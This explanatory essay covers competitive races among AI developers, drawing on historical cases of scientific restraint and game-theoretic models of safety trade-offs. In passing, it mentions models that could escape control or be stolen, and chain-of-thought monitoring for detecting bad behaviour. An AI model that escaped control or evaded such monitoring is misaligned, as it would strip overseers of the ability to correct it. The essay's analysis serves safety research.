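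No known calculation supports either version. Kent, a physicist, found no probability estimate in the 1946 report, and no results that could be used to derive one. Bethe wrote that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton, and in 2000 suggested through a colleague that Compton had made the figure up. Kent replies that Compton never corrected the article, so Compton may well have considered a risk of that size the highest acceptable. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone gives an expected death toll of roughly 7,000.

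The check took a few physicists a modest amount of time and gave the right answer. Ord still doubts that they managed the risk well. Secrecy kept outside experts from reviewing the calculations, and the people doing them wanted the bomb to work. Los Alamos physicists also made a serious mistake on a similar problem later. They assumed that one form of lithium would contribute nothing to the explosion in the 1954 Castle Bravo test, but it contributed a great deal, and the bomb went off with three times the force they had predicted.

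### The halt on recombinant DNA

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, called to ask what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and Berg put the experiment off. By 1973 other researchers had made the breakthrough, an easy way to join DNA from different species and copy it in bacteria, called recombinant DNA. The biologists were therefore already late by Szilárd's standards, but few laboratories had begun using the method.

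In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking biologists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria toxin or antibiotic-resistance genes they did not already carry. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours, to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. The group asked only for caution with a third kind, putting animal DNA into bacteria. The letter had no legal force, yet researchers seem to have followed it.

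The halt lasted about seven months. In February 1975, some 150 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and replaced it with containment rules that were stricter for experiments that seemed more dangerous. Low-risk work needed little more than good laboratory habits, while the riskiest permitted work needed sealed rooms with airlocks. The scientists also required biological barriers, such as bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. They still ruled out a few experiments, including some with genes from highly dangerous germs.

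In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, turned these ideas into rules for the laboratories it funded. It relaxed them within a few years as no evidence of harm appeared. Biologists had a short delay, followed by some years of paperwork and special equipment. It's hard to say what they gained. Nobody has traced an epidemic to recombinant DNA, but if most of the experiments were harmless, that would have been true without Asilomar too. The scheme did at least let biologists tighten or loosen the rules as they learned more, which a simple ban would have made harder.

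As commercial interest quickly grew, so did the temptation to cut corners. In 1977 a team in San Francisco, racing a group at Harvard to clone the gene for insulin, used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. The team destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier, and the public heard about it only months later. The Soviet Union committed a more serious breach, which stayed hidden for much longer. It sent scientists to Asilomar, where the organisers had left biological warfare off the agenda. At the time it was expanding a secret biological weapons programme, in which it went on to use genetic engineering.

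### Mirror-image bacteria

Many of the molecules of life could exist in a left-handed or a right-handed form, like gloves. All known organisms build DNA from right-handed parts and proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Evolution cannot produce one, because it would have to flip every molecule at once, but biologists might eventually build one in a laboratory.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) that nobody should make mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural bacteria. They argue that immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules and could miss mirror bacteria. The viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect them, and many predators might be unable to digest them. Mirror bacteria could still feed on nutrients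 whose molecules are the same as their mirror images. The scientists could not rule out lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans.

Most of the group had begun as sceptics, and some had hoped to build mirror bacteria themselves. The group judged that building them was at least a decade away. Two of the authors estimated 10 to 30 years in Think Global Health.

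The group rejected the kind of containment that biologists had chosen at Asilomar. A laboratory could make a mirror bacterium that depends on an artificial nutrient, but somebody could then fairly easily engineer the dependence away. Antibiotics might protect some patients, but nobody could treat every forest and ocean. The group therefore recommended that funders not support attempts to create mirror bacteria, and that governments and scientists prevent the production of a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. It supported continued research on individual mirror molecules, because some could become long-lasting drugs and chemists can make them without bacteria.

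Katarzyna Adamala, who had been working towards a mirror cell, gave up the project. Scientists discussed the warning at meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, and a bioethics committee of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for science and culture, called for a precautionary moratorium. The main disagreement has been over which research to restrict. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China makes mirror-image enzymes, has argued that concern about an organism nobody knows how to build doesn't justify restricting research on mirror molecules. So far, a few people have given up a line of research because of the warning. Nobody yet knows whether scientists will still heed it when building such a cell becomes cheap.

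### What carries over to AI

| Case | Who had to agree | Commercial stakes | Clarity of the danger | Ease of detecting a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission secrecy, 1939 | A few laboratories in four countries | Modest: hopes of nuclear power | Leading physicists disagreed | Easy for publication, hard for secret work |
| Atmospheric ignition, 1942–45 | One project | None | A definite question that physicists could calculate | Nobody had a reason to cheat |
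| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Many laboratories | Small at first, soon large | Mostly guesswork | Hard: ordinary equipment was enough |
| Mirror bacteria, since 2024 | The few laboratories able to try | Small | Clear mechanism, uncertain scale | Fairly easy while the materials are rare |
| Frontier AI, 2026 | A handful of companies | Enormous | Experts disagree | Chips are countable, better algorithms are hard to see |

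Researchers on AI risk have studied these cases for over a decade. Katja Grace wrote separate long studies of Szilárd and Asilomar for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. Both stories had become standard examples of scientists heading off a danger. MIRI's *New report* (2015) says the Szilárd study was meant to check whether the basic story was true and whether it held lessons for AI. AI Impacts, a research project, notes in its summary of that study that the nuclear threat was fairly new and that people probably expected it to arrive rather abruptly. Many people expect the same of advanced AI.

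Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, also starts the comparison with AI by asking how novel the danger was. Asilomar looks less like AI in this respect, because biologists had handled dangerous germs for decades and already had sealed laboratories to copy, while AI developers have much less experience of containing something that can look for a way out. AI researchers met at the same conference centre in 2017 and agreed on a set of principles, but they did not have the NIH's power over funding.

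That power probably explains much of why the 1974 halt held across many more laboratories, while Joliot's refusal alone was enough to sink the 1939 plan. Ord connects the fission case with the "unilateralist's curse". If ten teams each judge for themselves whether a step is safe, and nine decide against it, the most optimistic team still takes it. A vote can correct this, as it did for a few weeks at Columbia, but only among people who accept the result, and Joliot had no part in that vote.

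Gatekeepers can help when a vote would not. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* covers only six cases that resemble AI development. It lists conditions that seem to make self-governance more likely, including an obvious risk, a small field, a government that looks ready to intervene, and support from gatekeepers such as journals. Breit only needed editors to agree, and the NIH could withhold grants. AI companies, however, publish on their own websites and raise money from investors and customers. Suppliers of chips and computing power may be their closest equivalent to a gatekeeper, but these suppliers earn more when AI companies build more.

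These cases differ most from AI in what the scientists had to give up. Berg's colleagues could put off two kinds of experiment and spend the year on others. Chemists can make mirror drugs without making mirror bacteria. An AI developer usually cannot remove a model's dangerous abilities and keep the rest, because training a model to repair software also helps it break into software. Ord adds that the physicists of 1939 faced a world war and were thinking about a weapon, whereas AI is a general technology that companies develop in peacetime. This should make restraint easier, although companies have an incentive to race.

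AI developers also have nothing like the safety factor, because nobody can yet calculate a single ratio that shows whether a model will escape control. People in the field have even disagreed about what "conservative" means, as Fermi and Szilárd did. Ord recalls that at a 2015 AI safety conference in Puerto Rico, AI researchers used the word to mean assuming slow progress, while safety researchers meant assuming fast progress.

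Developers could still copy the physicists' process and improve on it. Teller raised the question three years before the test, and Oppenheimer took it to someone with the power to stop the project. Ord suggests adding a "red team" told to make the strongest case against going ahead, and a separate group that analyses the problem without seeing the first group's reasoning. Kent would go further and have people agree on the acceptable level of risk well before an experiment, then have experts with no stake in it judge whether it meets that level.

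## Why competing teams take more risk than any of them wants

A team that takes time to check for danger may lose to one that doesn't. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models this problem mathematically. In the model, no team wants a disaster, but each cuts its precautions because the others might do the same.

### A race between two teams

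Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, representing its skill and resources, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. Only the winner's AI affects the outcome. It works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

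A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is the *enmity* between the teams. If e = 0, the team doesn't care who wins as long as the AI is safe. If e = 1, it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium can still be bad for everybody, since several teams might do better by changing together.

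The simplest case has two teams that know each other's capabilities. Call the leader's advantage Δ, and suppose the leader chooses safety s.

1. If the trailing team lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e), the chance that the leader's AI is safe times the value of a rival's safe win.
2. To overtake, the trailing team must make up the gap by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ. It then wins and can expect almost s − Δ.
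3. Overtaking pays if s − Δ is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.
4. A leader that wants to stay ahead can therefore afford safety of only Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e comes to more than 1.

With an advantage of 0.3 and full enmity (e = 1), the leader can keep safety at 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader can keep safety at 0.6, and the chance falls to 40%.

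At e = 0.5, both teams would be better off if they both chose complete safety. The leader would win without any risk, which is worth 1 to the leader and 0.5 to its rival, whereas in equilibrium they can expect only 0.6 and 0.3. But complete safety wouldn't last, because the trailing team could cut its own safety to just under 0.7, win, and expect almost 0.7 instead of 0.5. The leader would then cut its safety to get back in front, the trailing team would cut again, and so on until the leader reached 0.6, where the trailing team would no longer gain by overtaking.

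Under full enmity, however, the trailing team gets nothing from a rival's safe win, so only the leader is worse off for racing.

### Why knowing more about rivals can raise the risk

Armstrong and colleagues also examined how the danger depends on what the teams know. They gave each team a random level of skill between 0 and a maximum, µ. Skill matters more when µ is larger, because a team can gain at most one point by abandoning all its precautions, while skill can separate two teams by as much as µ points.

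In the first version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e, so the cut gains it εse/µ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, where n is the number of teams, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The cost is therefore ε/n. Gain and cost balance at

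s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

In the second version, each team knows only its own capability, x, and chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), again capped at 1. Strong teams are careful because they expect to win anyway, while weak teams take more risk. In the third version, every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader's safety is Δ/e as before, with Δ now the gap between the top two teams.

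The formulas give these chances of disaster at full enmity:

| What each team knows | Two teams, µ = 2 | Five teams, µ = 2 | Two teams, µ = 4 | Five teams, µ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% | 8% | 33% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

A team that doesn't know where it stands in the race can't tell whether cutting back on safety would change the result, so any cut would definitely increase the danger but might gain it nothing. If it knows it is slightly behind, it can calculate exactly how much it would need to cut to get ahead. The leader can make the same calculation, so races become most dangerous when the teams are closest.

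When teams know only their own capabilities, the winner is dangerous only if it is weak, which means every other team was weak too. The probability of this falls roughly in proportion to 1/µⁿ, where µ is the importance of skill and n is the number of teams. The probability that the top two teams are close falls more slowly, in proportion to 1/µ.

In this model, disaster is always least likely when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Private knowledge can be more dangerous than public knowledge. With two teams, e = 0.5 and µ = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 78% if each team knows only its own capability and 67% if both teams know both capabilities.

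Adding teams nearly always raises the chance of disaster, except when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a great deal. In that case, a larger field is less likely to have a weak winner. For example, at e = 0.5 and µ = 5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Armstrong and colleagues still recommend encouraging teams to merge and reducing enmity between them, such as by sharing technology or agreeing on common aims.

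All of this concerns information about *capabilities*. The teams already know how dangerous each safety level is, so the result gives no reason to keep quiet about a newly discovered hazard.

### Luck

The best team always wins in the 2013 model, which is a lot to assume about research. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, added luck. They write k for a team's capability minus its safety, and give the first of two teams this chance of winning:

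exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂))

The number m is the *decisiveness* of the race. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning if m = 1 and a 98% chance if m = 20. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, since cutting a corner is more likely to change who wins.

Luck also changes the result about information. When rivals can see each other's positions, they may find that they are close and cut their precautions drastically, or that they are far apart and feel less pressure to cut them. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the first effect outweighs the second only in very decisive races. In the example they plot, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge when m is above about 6, and safer below that.

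They illustrate this with Sputnik. President Eisenhower had not treated the American satellite programme as urgent, but made it a priority after the Soviet launch in October 1957 showed that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead. The United States launched its own satellite four months later. Around the same time, American officials believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and hurried to build their own. By 1961 they had learned that the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Both cases show that beliefs about a rival change how fast a country moves, but they provide little evidence about precautions, which are the subject of the theory.

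Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider the case where the loser runs dangerous tests too. Each side then gets only part of the benefit of its own care, so it takes less. When neither side knows its own or its rival's capability, enmity is full, and both sides' precautions count equally, each side chooses half the safety it would if only the winner could cause a disaster. This case is probably closer to AI than the original, because a company's model can escape or be stolen even if the company isn't in first place.

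### Races that go on for years

Teams in the 2013 model choose once, but companies choose repeatedly and can react to each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can change speed at any moment, from a full stop to a maximum of 1. Safety knowledge grows at a steady rate g, below the firms' top speed. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays within what safety knowledge can handle. Once that firm goes further, a disaster could happen at any time and end both firms' profits.

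The result depends on how dangerous racing is, which Fudenberg and Koh reduce to one number, the effective hazard. It also depends on how fast a firm's profit grows with its own capability (α) and how fast that profit shrinks as its rival's capability grows (β).

- **Below (1 − g)(α − β)**, the firms race, and lasting restraint is not an equilibrium.
- **Between that and (1 − g)α**, racing and restraint are both equilibria.
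- **Above (1 − g)α**, restraint is an equilibrium and all-out racing no longer is.

With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. Selfish firms can hold back when a technology seems dangerous enough, and race when the danger seems tolerable. Between the boundaries, both firms would be better off holding back, but a firm that slows down when its rival never will only gives away its lead. In one worked example, the leader gets 0.3448 by racing and 0.3396 by trying a slowdown. Whether firms in this middle range race or hold back depends on what each expects the other to do.

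In Fudenberg and Koh's model, information about rivals encourages restraint, the opposite of its effect in the 2013 model. Firms can hide new capabilities for a fixed time before deploying them. The longer the delay, the bigger the lead a firm can build before its rival notices, and the more tempting it is to cheat. At some levels of danger, firms will keep holding back only if the delay is short.

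The two results differ because of when the information arrives. If teams choose only once, knowing a rival's position helps them calculate how much safety to give up. If they choose repeatedly, it also lets them respond when a rival speeds up, and the prospect of that response discourages the rival from speeding up. Frontier developers mostly choose repeatedly, so some openness about internal models or computing use probably makes them safer. The 2013 result may matter more near the end of a race, when a team that falls behind has no time to respond.

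### How much faster, and for how many teams

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to quantify the problem by modeling three labs in a "takeoff period", which starts with AI that automates the engineering side of machine learning and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides what share of its computing power to use to make its models more capable. If the labs race, they use half and finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule sets the share that is best for the labs jointly, they use 0.06% and finish in 69 months, with a 6% chance of catastrophe.

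The labs are equally selfish in both cases, but a racing lab accepts another month's delay only if it lowers the total hazard by at least 0.083, while under the common rule a reduction of 0.0025 is enough. Impatience for profit accounts for 0.0025 of the racing lab's figure. Another 0.005 comes from each lab counting only a third of the danger it creates, and the remaining 0.075 comes from the hope of beating the others to a commercial prize.

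These numbers are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and adjusted the importance of arriving first until the labs raced at that speed, so the prize was bound to be large. The comparison is more useful for showing how far apart the two outcomes can be when nobody's values differ.

Gan's figures for different numbers of labs agree with the 2013 report. The chance of catastrophe is 53% with two racing labs, 75% with three and 81% with four. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion in another way. In its model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and they put a larger share into speed when the industry is split into more firms. Beyond a critical number of firms, they race even though reaching artificial general intelligence has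 a negative expected value for them and each would prefer that nobody reached it.

### When safety doesn't cost speed

Some precautions help a team compete, contrary to the models' assumption that every precaution slows a team down. Training on human preferences, for example, made chatbots both better behaved and more useful, so companies had commercial reasons to do it. A team will take any such precaution whatever its rivals do. The models apply to the others, such as a six-month delay to study a result nobody understands.

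Cheaper or better safety measures can also lead teams to take more risk elsewhere. Gan tried raising the share of computing power that every lab used for safety from 5% to 25%. The racing labs responded by raising the share they used for capabilities from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe fell to about 54%, a much smaller drop than the common rule achieved.

Another strong assumption is that competitors know the danger in advance, and relaxing it can make them more or less cautious. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that the advantage of being first can make firms deploy too early, but that firms may also let a rival run the experiments and learn from the results. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, countries learn over time how to make a technology less risky. A laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile waits until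 it has caught up before using the technology. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of that work, a wide gap between competitors lowers the risk when enmity is low and raises it when enmity is high, whereas in the 2013 model a wide gap always lowered the risk.

The 2013 model is too optimistic in one respect. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model gives every firm a payoff of zero after a disaster, so the disaster hurts them all equally. But many disasters would mainly hurt people who own no part of any AI company. A firm that expects to survive the harm it causes has less reason to be careful than any team described so far.

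### Openness

Developers who hide their work may encourage cheating, but publishing it may lead to a closer, more dangerous race. Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, argues that whether developers should publish depends on what they publish.

Sharing algorithms and source code narrows the gap between rival teams. Suppose a team has a working AI and needs six more months to build and test the controls for it. A team with a year's lead can take that time and still be ahead. If everyone has the same code, a team that stops for six months falls behind less careful teams, and the more teams are near the front, the more likely it is that one of them will go ahead without the controls. A safe AI might also run a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, and only a team with a comfortable lead could accept that.

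Openness also has advantages. Bostrom thinks outsiders may help more with safety than with capability, because developers can fool themselves more easily about whether a system is safe than about whether it works. A believable promise to share the benefits of AI would also give the losers less to fear. In the formula for the two-team race, if openness cuts the leader's advantage from 0.3 to 0.1 at full enmity, the chance of disaster rises from 70% to 90%. If it also cuts enmity to 0.2, the chance falls to 50%. Openness makes this race safer only if it reduces enmity by a larger proportion than it reduces the lead.

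Bostrom concludes that developers should be open about their goals and share safety methods, as long as sharing them reveals little else. Openness about capabilities has mixed effects. Openness about science and code does little harm while dangerous AI is far off, because the information would spread anyway. A developer could start open and stop sharing later, but then rivals would have little reason to trust its promise to share.

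Gan reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about publishing capability research, arguing that if every lab published every finding immediately, none could get ahead. Labs would then gain nothing by hurrying and would slow to the pace set by their common rule. The disagreement is mostly about what "open" means, because Bostrom assumes a team can still win by adding a last step in private, while Gan assumes it can't. Gan accepts that real releases come late, that labs keep some research back, and that foreign rivals can read what they publish. As long as that is true, Bostrom's warning is the safer guide to releasing code.

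### The unilateralist's curse

Teams that aren't rivals can still take too much risk, because the most optimistic of them can act alone. This is the unilateralist's curse, which Ord saw in the fission case. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that it can happen even when everyone wants what is best for all. In the paper's model, each person sometimes makes an honest mistake about whether a step would do more good than harm.

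If the step is in fact harmful, and each of N teams has a probability p of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If five teams each have a 10% chance of error, the chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the chance that at least one proceeds is 41%. With twenty teams, it is 88%. The paper's examples include Australia's rabbits. Many landowners could have released rabbits, but it took only one. Thomas Austin let out a dozen or two in 1859 for hunting, thinking they could do little harm.

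The formula assumes that the teams make their mistakes independently. AI developers read the same papers and hire each other's staff, so they will often be wrong together. If they always were, the chance that at least one team errs would be only 10%, and for real teams it is probably between 10% and 41%. Competition makes errors more likely, because people who badly want to go ahead find it easier to believe that they safely can. If it doubled each team's chance of error to 20%, the chance that at least one errs would be 67%, assuming independent mistakes.

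Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity*, under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone. They can pool their evidence first. If they can't, each should estimate the step's value as if everyone else had considered it and decided against it. In one of their examples, a person should act only if the step seems better than neutral by 0.54 times the typical error when there are two people, and by the full typical error when there are four.

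Giving every team a veto would only reverse the problem. If each of five teams has a 10% chance of objecting to a good step, they will block 41% of good steps.

*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects to the remedy and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't support it. Reformers and inventors have often been right to ignore their colleagues. The objection is fair for most decisions, because people can usually correct a mistake afterwards. It is much weaker for a step that nobody could undo, because past successes wouldn't help people recover from a failure.

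### Signs of pressure today

Early on, OpenAI wrote in its Charter that it was concerned about late-stage development becoming "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes this passage in arguing for joint safety research. By the end of 2025, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) judged that competition was driving a race to the bottom, with firms largely planning to deal with catastrophic risks when they arose.

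Some officials now defend the trade-off openly. The US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, called military AI a race and said the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security.

Company leaders, by contrast, say they would like to go slower. Fudenberg and Koh note that after Amodei called for pacing in September 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. People caught in a race they dislike would say this, but so would people who want to look responsible without giving anything up. And a company can sometimes resist the pressure, since OpenAI halted some of its training for two weeks that summer without waiting for anyone else.

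A laboratory experiment gives some idea of how people behave in such a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of players chose repeatedly between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices also raised a player's own chance of a setback if they won or tied, up to 10%, 60% or 90%.

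Players were no more careful when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, although the researchers had predicted they would be. Players' general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices either. Their rival's choices did seem to matter. In an analysis of 338 players, the odds of choosing Unsafe nearly doubled after the other player had done so. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, though this result was less robust. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so somebody should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on them. The players also risked only their own winnings, whereas an AI developer puts other people at risk.

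*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest survey of expert opinion. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of risk over three rounds using the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read each other's reasons and then revise. They put competitive dynamics, meaning a race between developers or states that leads them to release unsafe systems, among the five most severe risks. They estimated a 16.6% chance (95% confidence interval 12.0% to 21.6%) that it would cause catastrophic harm by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as usual. Many of them also said that race pressure makes the other severe risks worse.

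"Catastrophic" here could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, which is a much lower threshold. The percentages are averages of personal judgements that can't be checked against a record of past AI catastrophes. When all the experts picked the three risks that worried them most, competitive dynamics didn't make the top five.

The experts also estimated the risks if companies and governments made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce them. Their estimate for competitive dynamics fell from 16.6% to 7%, one of the largest drops in the study. They may think racing is easier to fix than most of the other dangers, although Saeri and colleagues caution that a risk with a high initial estimate has further to fall.

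## What makes rival teams cooperate

In some contests, a developer does better by being careless whatever its rival does, which makes racing very hard to fix. In others, a developer does best by being careful as long as its rival is careful too, and the main obstacle is that neither side is confident enough that the other will be careful.

### Prisoner's dilemmas and stag hunts

In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each side does better by being careless, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both were careful. In a *stag hunt*, each side does better by being careful if the other is careful, but not otherwise. The name comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story about hunters who can catch a stag only if everyone stays at his post. Any of them can leave to catch a hare, which is a smaller but certain meal.

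Here is a stag hunt between two AI developers. Each number is how much one developer values that outcome, and its rival faces the same choices.

| | Rival is careful | Rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer is careful** | 3 | 0 |
| **Developer is careless** | 2 | 1 |

Let p be the chance that the rival is careful. Being careful is worth 3p on average, and being careless is worth 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1. A team therefore does better by being careful if 3p > p + 1, which means that p must be greater than 1/2.

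Now suppose both developers learn that mutual carelessness is more dangerous than they thought, so the value of that outcome falls from 1 to 0.5. The expected value of carelessness is then 1.5p + 0.5, and being careful is the better choice if p exceeds 1/3. A developer that puts the chance of a careful rival at 40% would have been careless before learning this but would now take precautions, even though it trusts its rival no more than before.

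The example becomes a prisoner's dilemma if the value of being careless against a careful rival rises from 2 to 4. Against a careful rival, a developer then gets 4 by being careless and 3 by being careful. Against a careless rival, it gets 1 by being careless and 0 by being careful. Even complete trust doesn't help, because a developer that is sure its rival will be careful still gains by being careless.

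Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the AI companies' situation in 2026 as a classic prisoner's dilemma. That may be too gloomy, because the companies interact repeatedly. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, point out that repetition can make a prisoner's dilemma more like the milder stag hunt. All three worked at OpenAI when they wrote the paper.

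Suppose two developers play the prisoner's dilemma above for four rounds, and each chooses one of two plans. It can be careless in every round, or it can be a *copier*, which is careful in the first round and then does whatever its rival did in the previous round.

- Two copiers get 3 in every round, for a total of 12 each.
- A copier that meets a careless rival gets 0 once and 1 three times, for a total of 3. The rival gets 4 once and 1 three times, for a total of 7.
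- Two careless developers get 1 in every round, for a total of 4 each.

Copying is the better strategy if the chance that the rival is also a copier exceeds 1/6, a much lower threshold than in the single stag hunt. But copying works only if developers can see what their rivals did and have another round in which to respond. If both know which round is the last, each has a reason to cheat in it. Askell and colleagues add that a sudden leap in capability could put one company years ahead, leaving the others no way to retaliate. They also concede that being first may be less valuable than people assume, since latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. If so, developers would have little to gain from being careless in order to finish first.

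### Five factors that favour care

Askell and colleagues name five factors that make companies more likely to cooperate, by which they mean keeping up an acceptable level of precaution while still competing on everything else. Each factor corresponds to one number in the stag hunt. If a, b, c and d stand for the original values 3, 0, 2 and 1, care pays when

p > (d − b) / ((a − c) + (d − b))

| Factor | What changes for a developer | Change in the example | Chance of a careful rival needed |
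|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | It thinks its rival is more likely to be careful | p rises from 40% to 60% | Still 1/2, but p now exceeds it |
| Shared upside | It gains more when both are careful | a rises from 3 to 4 | 1/3 |
| Low exposure | It loses less when only it is careful | b rises from 0 to 0.5 | 1/3 |
| Low advantage | It gains less by being careless alone | c falls from 2 to 1 | 1/3 |
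| Shared downside | It loses more when both are careless | d falls from 1 to 0.5 | 1/3 |

With these numbers, each point of protection for a careful developer against a careless rival is twice as effective as each point added to the reward for both being careful. With real payoffs, raising the reward could easily be more effective.

OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a short companion to the paper, gives examples from other industries. When the European Union required lead-free solder, manufacturers that complied had little to fear from those that didn't, because noncompliant products could not be sold there (low exposure). A company gains little by making USB connectors that ignore the standard, because they won't fit most devices (low advantage). After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, American power companies created the Institute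 of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants, because one company's accident had damaged public trust in all of them (shared downside).

AI developers lack some of these supports. A connector with the wrong shape fails immediately, but a poorly tested model may work well for customers until it causes a disaster. The solder example also depends on a law.

Raising the shared downside can also backfire. Suppose that, in the prisoner's dilemma, mutual carelessness becomes so dangerous that its value falls to −1. A developer with a careless rival now does better by being careful, which gives it 0, than by being careless too. The game has become *chicken*, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes that the other will swerve. Being careful is the better choice only if the chance that the rival is careful is below 1/2, so a developer that trusts its rival takes more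 risk. Askell and colleagues exclude such games from their claims about trust. AI development probably isn't much like chicken, though, because if one developer can cause the disaster alone, its rival can't escape by being careful.

### Putting the factors to work

Askell and colleagues (2019) propose four strategies, one of which is to correct false beliefs, such as the belief that companies' interests conflict more than they do. Hostile talk about rivals can become self-fulfilling, because a company that expects its rivals to be careless has less reason to be careful itself. This still seems to be a problem. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China" in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and said that it can help people justify pressing ahead.

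Joint safety research also helps, because it shows each company what the others are working on and any method they find makes precautions cheaper for all of them. The paper judged such work across institutions fairly limited in 2019, partly because companies find it hard to separate their research from their product plans. Later work more often involved several companies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, recall starting a cross-industry paper on *chain-of-thought monitorability*, which is how far people can detect bad behaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works. This is a natural subject for cooperation because all the companies benefit if that reasoning stays readable, but one company might gain an edge from a design that nobody can read.

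The paper also recommends opening more of AI development to outsiders, for example by explaining release decisions or inviting visitors into the laboratory. Companies can do this in small steps, each waiting for the other to match it before going further. A company that cheats at an early step gains little because its rival has not yet revealed much.

The remaining strategy is to reward high standards and penalise low ones. Customers and colleagues can praise or criticise a company, and governments can fine it. Askell and colleagues also suggest giving cooperative developers early access to new computing hardware. That would be a strong incentive now that computing power limits so much of what developers can do, but a chip supplier would have to favour careful customers over those who pay most.

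### How a norm forms

A norm is a practice that people follow partly because they expect others to follow it and to object to anyone who doesn't. In an industry, a norm often starts when one company does something unusual, such as publishing its test results. Customers or recruits then ask other companies why they don't do the same. The norm is established once a company that skips the practice has to explain why.

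Companies are more likely to keep a norm if somebody can detect a breach and punish it. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) inspects nuclear plants and shares the results within the industry, and it has an agreement with the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can impose penalties. American chemical companies set up their own programme, Responsible Care, without a similar agreement with a regulator. Askell and colleagues report that INPO is generally considered more successful and suggest that access to penalties may explain the difference. In a 2000 study, Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that members of Responsible Care improved their environmental records more slowly than non-members. Companies with poor records may have joined to improve their reputations.

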